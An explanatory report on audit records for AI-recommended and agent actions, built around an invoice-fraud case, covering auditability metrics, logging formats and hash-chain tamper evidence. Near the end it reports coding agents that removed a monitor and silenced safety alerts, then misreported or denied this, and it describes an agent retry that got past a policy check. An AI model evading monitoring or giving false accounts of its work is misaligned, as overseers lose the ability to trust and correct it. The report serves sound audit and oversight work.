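# Human-Readable Records of AI-Recommended Actions, and Whether Visible Accountability Changes What Users Do

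## What a record of an AI-recommended action is for

An AI-recommended action is a step that an AI system proposes and a person accepts, changes or rejects. The term also covers steps that an AI agent carries out under a person's authority, using tools such as email, databases or a web browser. A human-readable record preserves what the system proposed and what the responsible person saw and did. Organisations keep these records to investigate failures and audit routine work. Some also hope that users who know about the record will check the AI's advice more carefully.

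Suppose a company uses an AI purchasing assistant that reads invoices, looks up suppliers and prepares payments. It recommends paying an invoice for 18,400 euros. The supplier is genuine, but a fraudster has sent the company a forged email announcing new bank details, and the supplier file now holds the fraudster's account number. A clerk approves the payment, and the company discovers the fraud a week later. This kind of crime is common. Forged payment instructions belong to a category called business email compromise. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put 2025 losses from that category at $3 billion, second only to losses from investment fraud.

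Four people now want different answers. The investigator needs to know when the forged email arrived, who or what entered the new account number, which data the assistant read before making its recommendation, and whether any check raised an alert. The clerk wants to show what was on the screen at the moment of approval. If the assistant displayed "supplier verified" and left out that the account number was two days old, the approval looks very different from one given despite a warning. The manager has to decide whether this was one clerk's mistake or a weakness that affects every invoice. That requires the records of other payments, as well as knowing whether company policy required a phone call after a change of bank details and whether anyone made it. The supplier, which cannot see into the company's systems, needs to know where the money went, whether the forged email came from its own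 mailbox, and when it will be paid.

### Logs, traces and audit records

A log is a chronological record of system activities, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *audit log* in its glossary. The company in the example has several, including logs from the mail server, the supplier database and the bank portal. A trace is narrower but much more detailed. It is the full step-by-step output of one agent run, including every tool call and any reasoning the model wrote down. An audit record is the part of the logged data that the company keeps so that someone can later reconstruct and judge the action. NIST's definition of *audit trail* includes that purpose, since it requires the trail to be sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from inception to result. These terms are not always used consistently. Some security experts use "log" only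 for the output of one software package and "trail" for the whole history of an event across several logs, but NIST's general handbook, *An Introduction to Computer Security*, treats the two words as synonyms.

The trace of the assistant's run may hold hundreds of entries and still be a poor audit record if it lacks the one thing the clerk needs, the screen as it looked before the click. TechTarget, a trade publication on business technology, makes this point with an example from hiring, in which software interviews the candidates and summarises their answers, and a recruiter chooses from the summaries. An ordinary audit trail will show that the recruiter approved a candidate, and when, but not what the candidate said that the summary left out. TechTarget calls a record that also covers the available evidence, what the AI did with it, and what the reviewer saw a "decision trail".

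Accountability is the expectation that a person may have to justify a decision to someone who can reward or penalise them. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge what happened, and auditing is making that judgement. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions but defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. The paper argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That is nearly true by definition in the paper's sense of accountability, but false in the everyday sense. The company can hold the clerk to account for 18,400 euros because the clerk's name is beside an approval, even if the system kept nothing that would help the clerk's defence.

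### How a clerk comes to approve a bad payment

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which deals with AI in diagnosis, includes in the term cases where people defer to the system even though their own judgement would have led them to the correct answer. So the clerk may know that a new account number calls for a phone call and still not make it when there is a confident recommendation on the screen.

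Following wrong advice is a commission error, and missing a problem that the assistant did not flag is an omission error. The clerk made both with one click, by paying the invoice as the assistant recommended and by not checking the changed account, which the assistant had not flagged. A stored copy of the recommendation documents the commission error. The omission error leaves no entry because nobody made the check, so an investigator can see it only if the record also includes what the assistant had available but did not display. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) links this to older research on how people work with machines, which found that they pay less attention to channels that automation already handles. In the paper's medical case, this implies that a clinician will probably not notice a finding the AI has left out.

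Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. After the fraud, the clerk may well swing from over-reliance to under-reliance and hold back valid invoices for days while suppliers wait to be paid. Each refusal is an override, a user's decision to reject or change the AI's recommendation. A manager cannot tell from the number of overrides alone whether the clerk is catching bad invoices or has stopped trusting good ones, and so might mistake a rise after the incident for better checking.

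### Three claims about such records

People claim that records of AI-recommended actions make it possible to reconstruct what happened, help readers find errors, and change the behaviour of those who know they are being recorded. NIST's handbook lists all three as benefits of audit trails in general. The claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A record can be tested by giving it to someone who was not there, in a case where the truth is known, and seeing whether they can reconstruct what happened. Nian and colleagues, who divide the requirements for a sound reconstruction into five dimensions, show how it can fail with an agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it should not have. The record contains the database query and the email, but omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked, a retry with modified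 content, and a human approval of the second version. An auditor who sees only the query and the email cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy, and so can reach the wrong verdict even though every line of the record is accurate.

Finding errors is harder than explaining them. The investigator of the invoice knows that there was a fraud and roughly where to look, while a supervisor going through Tuesday's two hundred payments knows neither. Evidence that a record helps people find errors has to come from readers at work. One way to get it is to insert known wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, and count how many the readers catch and how many sound payments they wrongly stop. A complete record can fail this test because nobody can follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors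 from 13 countries, treats legibility, whether people can understand an agent's actions, as a separate principle from auditability, whether they can reconstruct them. A record can also fail because nobody opens it. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin drawn from the handbook, warns that even the best-planned trail is of limited value without timely review.

The claim about behaviour concerns what the user does before clicking. It depends on visible accountability, meaning accountability that the interface shows the user, for example through a named approval or a notice that someone will review the decision. The user may expect to justify how they decided (process accountability) or to answer only for the result (outcome accountability). Good evidence comes from comparing people who do the same work with and without the notice, preferably assigned at random, and scoring their decisions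 against the right answers. The quality of the stored record has little bearing on this claim.

Computer security practitioners have assumed for decades that recording users' actions changes their behaviour. NIST advises managers that users are less likely to try to circumvent security policy if they know that an audit log will record what they do. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for US government systems, adds that an audit mechanism deters only people who know that it exists and that someone actively uses it. But both sources concern deliberate violations. Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to break a rule, and a clerk who has not noticed the changed account number is not making that decision. Knowing about the record might make an honest, busy person check more carefully, but it might also have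 no effect or make their decisions worse.

Each claim can hold while the other two fail. If the company silently logs every step, it can reconstruct the fraud perfectly, but the logging won't affect a clerk who doesn't know about it. A daily list of payments to recently changed accounts might let a supervisor stop the invoice in time, though it would contain far too little detail to reconstruct what happened. A banner announcing that the company reviews approvals could change what the clerk does even if the logging had broken down months before. A vendor who replays an incident flawlessly has therefore given evidence only for the claim about reconstruction.

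### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is bookkeeping. The National Computer Security Center's *Auditing Issues In Secure Database Management Systems* traces "audit" to the Latin for hearing and to the official examination of accounts, in which the auditor checked entries against witnesses and vouchers. ATIS's telecommunications glossary still lists the accounting sense under *audit trail*. An auditor reads a ledger to find out whether it is true, so auditing has involved looking for errors from the start.

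Flight recorders help investigators reconstruct what happened on a flight. In 1957 a British firm built one that stored data magnetically on steel wire, and in 1963 the British government told the aircraft industry that all civil airliners would have to carry flight data recorders. Modern recorders sample dozens of parameters several times a second and also record cockpit sound, including the pilots' conversation. This combination of aircraft data and sound is a useful example for AI records, because an investigator with only the aircraft data often could not tell why the crew acted as they did.

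Hospitals that log who opens each patient's file rely more on the log's effect on behaviour. Staff need wide access in an emergency, so hospitals cannot simply lock the files, and they rely partly on employees knowing that someone may later ask why they looked. NIST describes a similar case in a personnel office. Access controls cannot stop employees from misusing records they are entitled to see, but an audit trail can reveal that one of them prints far more records than the average user, which may mean that they are selling personal data.

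### Why agents make it harder

In all these settings the record concerns a person, or a machine under a crew's direct control. An agent, by contrast, takes many steps between a person's instruction and the result. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a usage study that the AI company Anthropic published in early 2026. In the longest sessions, users let Anthropic's coding agent work for more than forty minutes without stopping it. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. The record of such a run has to cover the detours as well as the successes, but according to Nian and colleagues, traces often omit or only weakly represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. If the purchasing assistant passes the supplier lookup to a second agent, which calls an outside service, the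 log may include the second agent's call but not who started the chain.

Many agents also act through a user's own login, so the bank portal records the clerk's name whether the clerk or the assistant prepared the payment. Long before agents existed, NIST noted that when someone impersonates a user, the audit trail shows what happened but not who did it. An agent using the clerk's login creates the same problem, even when nobody means any harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a remedy called "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the agent proves both who it is and what the user has permitted it to do, and stays identifiable as an agent throughout. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the log should capture the chain of delegation as it stood at each call, because the final access token (the digital pass that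 the agent presents) does not by itself preserve that history.

A clerk who had to open the supplier file to make a payment would at least have had the account number in view. A clerk who approves the assistant's summary sees what the assistant selected, and does this so many times a day that it becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern harmless commands, so the figure alone proves little. Better evidence comes from a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the routine ones. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with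 an automatic check, so the exact rate may not carry over to a finance department. Even so, an entry that the clerk approved the invoice at 14:02 is good evidence that the clerk clicked, but not that anyone looked at the account number. To judge the clerk fairly, an investigator would also want the screen the clerk saw, how long it stayed open, and how many other approvals the clerk had given that day.

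## Deciding what to record

A company has to choose what its audit records contain before it knows which action will go wrong, because later analysis can't recover details that no system recorded. Nian and colleagues choose by working backwards from the finding an auditor needs to reach. They write this finding as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν (nu) is the judgement of whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ (sigma) is whatever protects the record against later changes.

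For the payment of 18,400 euros, s might be that the assistant sent the money to an account number that was two days old. The context would include a first draft that a payment rule blocked and a second that the clerk approved. The payment broke the company's rule that someone must phone the supplier after a change of bank details. The assistant acted for the clerk and relied on a second agent's supplier check, which is r, and the digital signatures that protect the entries are σ. An auditor who cannot fill in r knows that the company broke its own rule but not who or what broke it. Without σ, the other four parts may all be wrong, because someone could have edited the entries.

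### The five dimensions on the invoice run

Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record. Nian and colleagues call these properties the five dimensions of auditability. Suppose the invoice run contained twelve actions that matter for the audit. The assistant opened the invoice, looked up the purchase order and passed the supplier check to a second agent. The second agent queried the supplier file, called an outside company register and returned a summary. The assistant drafted the payment, but a payment rule blocked the draft because it had no order number, so the assistant drafted it again. It then asked the clerk for approval, the clerk approved, and the assistant submitted the payment to the bank. The company's log is missing the handoff to the second agent, the first draft and the block.

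| Auditor's question | Dimension | Metric | Invoice run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that have an entry | 9 of 12 = 0.75 |
| | | Record fidelity: average share of required fields that survive for those actions | 6 of 8 = 0.75 |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases visible in the record | 5 of 7 = 0.71 |
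| | | Gap burden: amount of activity in the missing phases | 2 steps |
| Did it comply? | Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle | 6 of 10 = 0.6 |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | 6 of 12 = 0.5 |
| Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: level 0 to level 3 | Level 0 |

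An action counts as covered if the log keeps at least one field about it. A log that recorded only that some tool ran, for each of the twelve actions, would score 1 for coverage and close to 0 for fidelity. In the example, each action needs eight fields: the time, the acting agent, the session, the tool, the arguments (the exact values passed to the tool), the result, the policy decision and the approval status. The log omits the arguments and the result. Coverage and fidelity are both 0.75, but fidelity is averaged over only the nine covered actions, so the log has 54 of the 96 fields in a full record, or 56%.

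A phase is a stretch of consecutive steps of the same kind, and this run had seven: intake, supplier check, first draft, block, second draft, approval and payment. With the first draft and the block missing from the log, the second draft looks like the only one. Phase coverage alone can hide the size of a gap, since one lost phase out of ten may be a single step or a thousand, and gap burden corrects for that. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the log cannot show whether a phase never happened or happened without leaving an entry, and they suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this. The other fractions have a similar problem, because the company can know that there were twelve actions only if it has some source besides the log. In practice, it would therefore calculate these scores on staged runs.

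The missing handoff hurts attribution more than coverage. It removes one action from the coverage score, but it also breaks the link between the clerk and the second agent's three steps, because that agent ran in its own session. Such gaps seem to be common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

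Integrity strength is rated on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The company's log is at this level because it is an ordinary database table. Level 1 uses storage that only accepts additions, level 2 links the entries cryptographically, and level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can verify.

### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

The decidability rate covers only structural rules, meaning those a machine can check, such as a requirement for prior approval before using a certain tool. Checking a structural rule against a record has three possible results: compliance, violation, or undecidable.

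Suppose the company has ten payment rules and four of them concern the account number. The account must be at a bank in the EU, it must not be on a list of known fraud accounts, no two suppliers may share it, and someone must phone the supplier if the number has changed in the past thirty days. The account number was one of the arguments the log dropped, so an auditor can use the log to check only the other six rules, however many payments it contains.

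Nian and colleagues prove the general point. A rule is decidable only if each required field appears in the record of at least one step that could bear on the rule. If a required field is missing from all of those records, logging more events in the same format does not help, because each new entry will lack that field too.

They say this is not a deep result, and the proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The result also depends on a strict reading of "required". Suppose a rule requires both a second signature and a phone call for payments above 15,000 euros. A record that shows only one signature proves a violation, even if it has no field for phone calls. So when a field is missing, an auditor can't establish compliance but can sometimes still establish a violation.

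Some fields add far more to decidability than others, although the fidelity score weights them equally. If the company starts storing the arguments, fidelity rises from 0.75 to 0.875 and decidability from 0.6 to 0.9. The rule about phone calls stays undecidable because the call takes place outside every system that writes to the log, so somebody would have to enter it by hand. A company can find such gaps with little effort by going through its rules one at a time and listing what an auditor would have to know to apply each one.

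The framework also includes audit detection latency, the time from a violation until the record contains enough evidence to establish it. A fraud with a latency of a few seconds could still go unnoticed for a week if nobody reads the record.

A run counts as auditable when its scores reach thresholds that the operator sets. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set them, and they have not yet used the framework to fully audit a deployed system. For now, the metrics are better suited to finding gaps in a record than to certifying that it is good enough.

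### What the reviewer saw and did

"The clerk must take reasonable care" is not a structural rule, and no single field can show whether the clerk followed it. A log could score 1 on every metric above and still not show this, because the metrics depend on which fields the company chose to require. The record therefore also has to cover the clerk's conduct.

The most important thing to record is the screen the user saw. The underlying data cannot replace it, because the same data could produce "supplier verified" in one version of the interface and a warning in the next. The record should also list what the assistant read but did not display, such as the age of the account number.

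The record should include any alternatives and uncertainty the screen displayed. If the screen let the clerk only approve or reject, the clerk had no visible option to hold the payment for a phone call. A confidence score the assistant calculated but never displayed belongs with the evidence the assistant had, since the clerk could not have used it. Where the screen showed no alternatives or no uncertainty, the entry should be "none", so that later readers don't think the information was left out by mistake.

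The time between the screen appearing and the click is the longest the clerk could have spent reading. A clerk who clicks after four seconds can't have made a phone call in that interval, so investigators can use short times as evidence of a missing check. Long times are of little use to them, because a clerk who clicks after forty seconds may not have made a call or even looked at the screen.

To record edits, a log has to store both the action the assistant proposed and the action the company carried out. If a clerk corrects an amount and then approves the action, a log that keeps only the final version will show an ordinary acceptance, and the statistics will omit the assistant's error.

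Reasons are harder to collect. The clerk needs to type them before the payment goes out, because a reason given after fraud comes to light is a defence rather than evidence of how the clerk decided. But if the form requires a reason for each of two hundred payments a day, the clerk will probably type "ok" every time. It makes more sense to ask only when the clerk overrides the assistant or the payment is unusual.

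Besides who supplied the evidence and who decided, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording three things that are easy to forget: who challenged the decision and what they said, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The paper is about much larger decisions than a payment, such as whether an AI laboratory should release a model. For a payment, the challenger may be a colleague or just an automatic rule. Whether anyone could still stop the payment depends on the bank's cut-off time and on who had the authority to call the bank. The outcome should be added later as a separate dated entry, so that nobody confuses what the company learned afterwards with what the clerk knew at the time.

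Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that the rest of the record must exist before anyone acts on the decision. An objection logged only afterwards shows that the objector was heard, but not that the objection could have changed anything. They also want later reviews to judge the decision rather than its outcome, so that someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly can use the record to defend it. They base these arguments on how other professions work, and the paper has no data on whether such records improve decisions.

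### A complete record

The following record covers the invoice payment. The names and reference numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Payment P-1187, Thursday 8 October 2026 |
| Task | On 5 October the finance manager asked the purchasing assistant to prepare all invoices due that week |
| Proposal | Pay invoice 7731 from Hartmann Packaging: 18,400 euros to the account ending 4471 |
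| Proposed by | Purchasing assistant, version 3.2, acting for A. Brandt, accounts payable clerk; a second agent did the supplier check |
| Evidence the assistant read | Invoice, purchase order, supplier file, outside company register |
| Rules | Order number: blocked the first draft at 13:58, passed the second. Amount limit: passed. Phone call after change of bank details: no check ran |
| Screen | "Supplier verified. Pay 18,400 euros?" Full copy in file S-1187 |
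| Available but not on screen | Account number changed on 6 October after an emailed request (see record C-0932); the supplier had used the old account for four years |
| Alternatives on screen | None except to reject |
| Uncertainty on screen | None |
| Decision | A. Brandt approved |
| Time | Screen opened 14:02:07, approval 14:02:11; the clerk's 63rd approval that day |
| Edits | None |
| Reason | None; the form did not ask for one |
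| Who could still stop it | The clerk or the finance manager, until the bank's cut-off at 16:00 |
| Action taken | Bank accepted 18,400 euros to the account ending 4471 at 14:02:14, as approved |
| Outcome (added 15 October) | Supplier reported that it had not received the money; company reported a fraud to the bank |

Software can fill in nearly all of this without the clerk's help. The record also divides responsibility more accurately than a log entry with the clerk's name would. Approving in four seconds does not look like careful checking, but the screen gave the clerk nothing to check, and no system enforced the company's rule about phone calls. The manager most needs to know about the unenforced rule, because it affects every supplier whose bank details change.

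The reference to record C-0932 is easy to overlook. The decisive change of account number happened two days before the payment, in a different run. A company could score perfectly on all five dimensions for the payment run and still be unable to say how the fraudster's account number got into the supplier file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies links like this, which trace a piece of data back to its source, as the part of an audit log that takes the most resources to record and search.

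Proposals differ on whether the record should show the clerk's real name. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person and explicitly reject a committee, function or title, because any of these can hide who is responsible. The logging format discussed next recommends a pseudonym or role for privacy. A role doesn't identify the clerk when several clerks share it. If the log uses pseudonyms and the real names are kept in a separate, restricted file, an investigator can identify the clerk but a casual reader cannot.

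### What the published formats include

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format for agents. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards but has not adopted this one. Every entry has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the entry was written before, during or after the action. The timing matters because an entry written afterwards can describe a blocked payment but cannot prove that the block came first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the August 2026 version of the draft requires an entry before any money moves and expects a second one afterwards.

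Under the draft, the log must not contain raw inputs and outputs and stores hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. Anyone with a copy of the data can recompute the hash and check whether it matches, but nobody can read the data from the hash. In a worked example from Sharif's earlier version, from March 2026, a payment agent transfers 500 pounds. The log records that the agent was 97% confident, evaluated two alternatives and followed version 3.2 of the payment policy. It does not identify the two alternatives, and the agent's reasoning and the values it sent to the sanctions check appear only as hashes.

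The draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses the problem that an ordinary log contains "payment executed" with no link to what the user wanted or approved. It defines four types of record, covering interactions with people, actions, delegations, and changes in the agent's permissions. The user's system, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, and a shared identifier connects them. The bank's record would describe the request the bank received, regardless of what the assistant reported. This design fits the invoice case well, but it is an outline with placeholder field names. Its sample action record states that an agent created a calendar event for a user but doesn't identify the event. This version of the draft expired on 19 November 2026.

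OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting monitoring data from software, already has conventions that developers can use. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends logging the name of the tool in each tool call, but leaves out the arguments and the result unless developers turn them on. User messages and model outputs are also off by default because they are large and sensitive. A developer who accepts the defaults ends up with the same two gaps as the invoice log. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, also from OpenTelemetry, adds the agent's name and version, the model, and the number of tokens (word fragments) used. TinyFish's commentary *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* explains that the conventions were designed for developers looking for bugs, and that an auditor has different questions. The conventions may still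 change, since TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* describes them as in development after their move to a separate repository.

| Part of the model record | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments and results | Hashes only | Preferably hashes; encrypted if included | Off by default |
| A plain approval | No entry type of its own | Interaction record, or a change in permissions | No field |
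| An override | Optional: person, reason, original action | Refusals count as interactions | No field |
| What the person saw | Optional hash of the context, when the agent refers a decision to a person | Prompts and responses, in a format left to another draft | Messages if switched on, but no screen |
| Who authorised the agent | Delegations between agents | Full chain from user to agent in each action record | Agent's identity only |

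None of the three formats has a field for how long the reviewer spent or for information the agent had but did not display. Sharif's override block comes closest to recording the reviewer's side, but it is meant for cases in which a person intervened. The draft has no dedicated place to record that a reviewer accepted the recommendation unchanged, as the clerk did and as most reviewers do most of the time. A company that adopts any of these formats will have to add the reviewer's fields itself.

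Nian and colleagues offer a short questionnaire, the Auditability Card, for people who have to judge a finished product. Its first five questions follow the five dimensions, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. They fill it in for Aegis, their own program that checks and logs an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis records full arguments and outputs and signs its entries, but it captures the chain of delegation only partly and has no way of its own to reconstruct lost logs. Such specific answers are more useful to a buyer than an assurance that the product keeps a complete audit trail.

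### How much to keep, and in what form

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that recording everything agents do is impractical. Their example is a bank whose agents take on new clients. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would cost the bank too much, and much of the data would sit with other companies that do not share it. They give no figure for the cost.

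A rough calculation for the invoice company suggests that disk space is not the main obstacle. Sharif recommends limiting each entry to 64 KB. At that size, two hundred payments a day with twelve entries each take up about 154 MB a day, or 38 GB in a working year. Full traces are much larger, because an agent often sends its accumulated text back to the model at every step. If that text averages 400 KB over fifty model calls, a log that stores each call whole grows by 20 MB per payment, or about a terabyte a year. A medium-sized company can afford that much storage, and it could avoid needing most of it by storing repeated text once.

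Recording does not slow the agent much either. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call over 1,000 calls, including both the policy check and the logging, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They developed Aegis themselves, but even a delay ten times as long would not matter for invoices.

Most of the expense of keeping a complete log comes from searching it, reviewing it and keeping it safe. The log holds the user's instructions, personal data from every file the agent opened, and sometimes details of access tokens, so it is a valuable target for thieves. It may also hold the model's written reasoning, which takes up a lot of space and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

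Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where traffic volume forced companies to log only a sample, such as one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works for estimating how much traffic of a certain kind there is, but it is a poor model for audit records. The investigator needs the record of one particular invoice, and a one-in-a-thousand sample would almost certainly have missed it.

Their other proposal, to record more when the stakes are higher, is more useful here. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise suggests full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But someone has to sort the actions in advance, and the fraudulent invoice looked routine because it came from a genuine supplier, matched a valid order and was within the limit. A company that sorted by amount alone might have kept only a summary of it. It would do better to sort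 by warning signs as well, such as a recent change of bank details. It could also keep full detail on every payment for some weeks and thin out the routine ones later, as long as it waits longer than frauds usually take to be discovered.

Whether to record raw content or hashes depends on which questions the company expects. Hashes can show whether two things are the same. If the log has a hash of the payment details that the clerk approved and another of the details that the bank received, an auditor can check whether they match without seeing the details. Other questions require the content itself. Three of the four rules about account numbers in the earlier example would become decidable if the log held the number, but none would with only a hash of the payment details. Similarly, the clerk could not use a hash of the screen to show that the warning was missing unless someone had kept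 a copy of the screen.

Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to. When the data is predictable, an outsider can guess it, compute the hash of each guess and look for a match. Someone who knew every other detail of a payment could test a list of account numbers this way. Sharif accepts that hashed entries may still contain personal data and requires companies to have a process for finding any that do.

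Both IETF drafts propose a similar compromise in which the log holds hashes and a separate store holds the content under stricter access control. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting content so that only a particular auditor can open it. The invoice company's log would show that a screen existed and that nobody has altered the copy, but only an investigator with a reason could view the copy. This works as long as the company keeps the content. If it empties the store after thirty days and the supplier complains on day forty, the log will still contain a valid hash, but nobody will be able to see what was on the screen.

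## Checking that the record is complete and true

The record of payment P-1187 helps the clerk only if the investigator believes it. In an ordinary database table, anyone with write access could change the clerk's four seconds to forty, or add a phone call that nobody made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. Completeness and resistance to tampering need separate evidence. Cryptography is good at exposing changes to a log, but it does little to show whether the log was incomplete or false from the start.

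### How a hash chain exposes a change

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to work through by hand. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 000 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
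|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant drafted a payment of 18400 euros | 000 | 0 × 7 + 18400 = 18400 | 400 |
| 2 | Clerk approved after 4 seconds | 400 | 400 × 7 + 4 = 2804 | 804 |
| 3 | Bank accepted payment to account ending 4471 | 804 | 804 × 7 + 4471 = 10099 | 099 |

To verify the chain, an auditor recalculates each entry's hash and compares it with the stored one. The auditor also checks that the "previous hash" in each entry matches the hash of the entry above it.

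Suppose a manager changes the 4 seconds to 40. The auditor now calculates 2840 for entry 2 and gets 840, but the entry still contains 804, so the check fails. If the manager replaces 804 with 840, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still lists 804 as the previous hash, so the link between them fails. Correcting that link changes the calculation for entry 3, whose hash should now be 351 instead of 099. The manager has to rewrite everything from the altered entry to the end of the log.

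A computer can do that in moments, because the hash function is public and requires no secret. The manager could also delete entry 2. The bank's entry then follows entry 1, its previous hash becomes 400, and its own hash becomes 271 (400 × 7 + 4471 = 7271). Both remaining entries pass every check. An auditor who receives only this file cannot tell that a clerk approved the payment or that the approval took four seconds. Removing the last entry is even easier, since the earlier ones need no recalculation.

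With the toy function, an approval after 1,004 seconds would also give 804, so the manager could change the recorded time to 1,004 seconds without changing any hash. But nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

### What a witness and a signature add

To catch a rewritten chain, the auditor needs something that the manager could not rewrite. *Halo-record*, a Help Net Security article about an open-source package that keeps hash-chained logs of agents' actions, describes the usual solution, in which a witness outside the company's control periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness stored "3 entries, 099" on the afternoon of the payment, the shortened chain fails because it has two entries and ends in 271. The chain with the false 40 seconds has the right number of entries but ends in 351, so it fails too. Even after the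 log grows to thousands of entries, the auditor can recompute the chain up to entry 3 and compare the result with the witness's copy.

A witness run by the company doesn't help the supplier, who has no reason to trust it. If the witness stores its two values at midnight, anyone with access can rewrite the 14:02 approval until then without leaving a trace. The company can shorten this window by having the witness store the values more often, which takes little effort because they are only a number and a hash.

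A digital signature is a code that a system computes from an entry with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder who gets into the database without the key can delete entry 2 but cannot sign the new version of the bank's entry. The company holds the key, so it can do both. Signatures therefore protect the log against people without the key, while an outside witness also protects it against the company. Signatures also help in a dispute, because the company cannot easily disown a log it has signed.

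### Who writes the record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these protections catch an entry that is false from the start. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes the model's requests to tools and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made aider log falsely in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that the tamper-evidence in a test implementation worked exactly as designed, but the aider runs show that this can happen even when the records are false.

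An agent's own summary of its work is even weaker evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened systems meant to catch AI misbehaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), one agent reported that its task was finished without mentioning that it had removed a monitor, then denied removing it when the user asked directly. The other told a researcher that it had sent no messages, as requested, but left out that it had also stopped safety alerts from reaching staff. A record containing only these reports would have shown no wrongdoing by either agent, so someone had to check the code and settings they had changed to find out what they had done.

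Logs also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, sometimes rejects a reply from the model, for instance because it contains several tool calls. Dai and colleagues found that the saved record then contains neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and each record looked complete. In August 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported a similar gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents. Copilot could summarise a file for a user without the audit log showing that it had accessed the file. Microsoft fixed the fault but, according to Korman, decided not to notify customers. A fix like this does not restore missing entries, so a customer investigating an earlier leak cannot treat a file's absence from the log as evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it.

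Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered, so it is a poor substitute for better evidence. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people whether each record looked altered. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. The people, by majority vote among three readers, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had first refined the alterations until a strong model could not detect them, so clumsier tampering would be easier to spot.

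They had much better results when their test environment kept its own ledger, outside the harness, of every program that ran, every file that changed, and what passed between the harness and the model. A simple program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or a rewrite. In 84 runs for which they had fixed the comparison rules in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no unaltered records.

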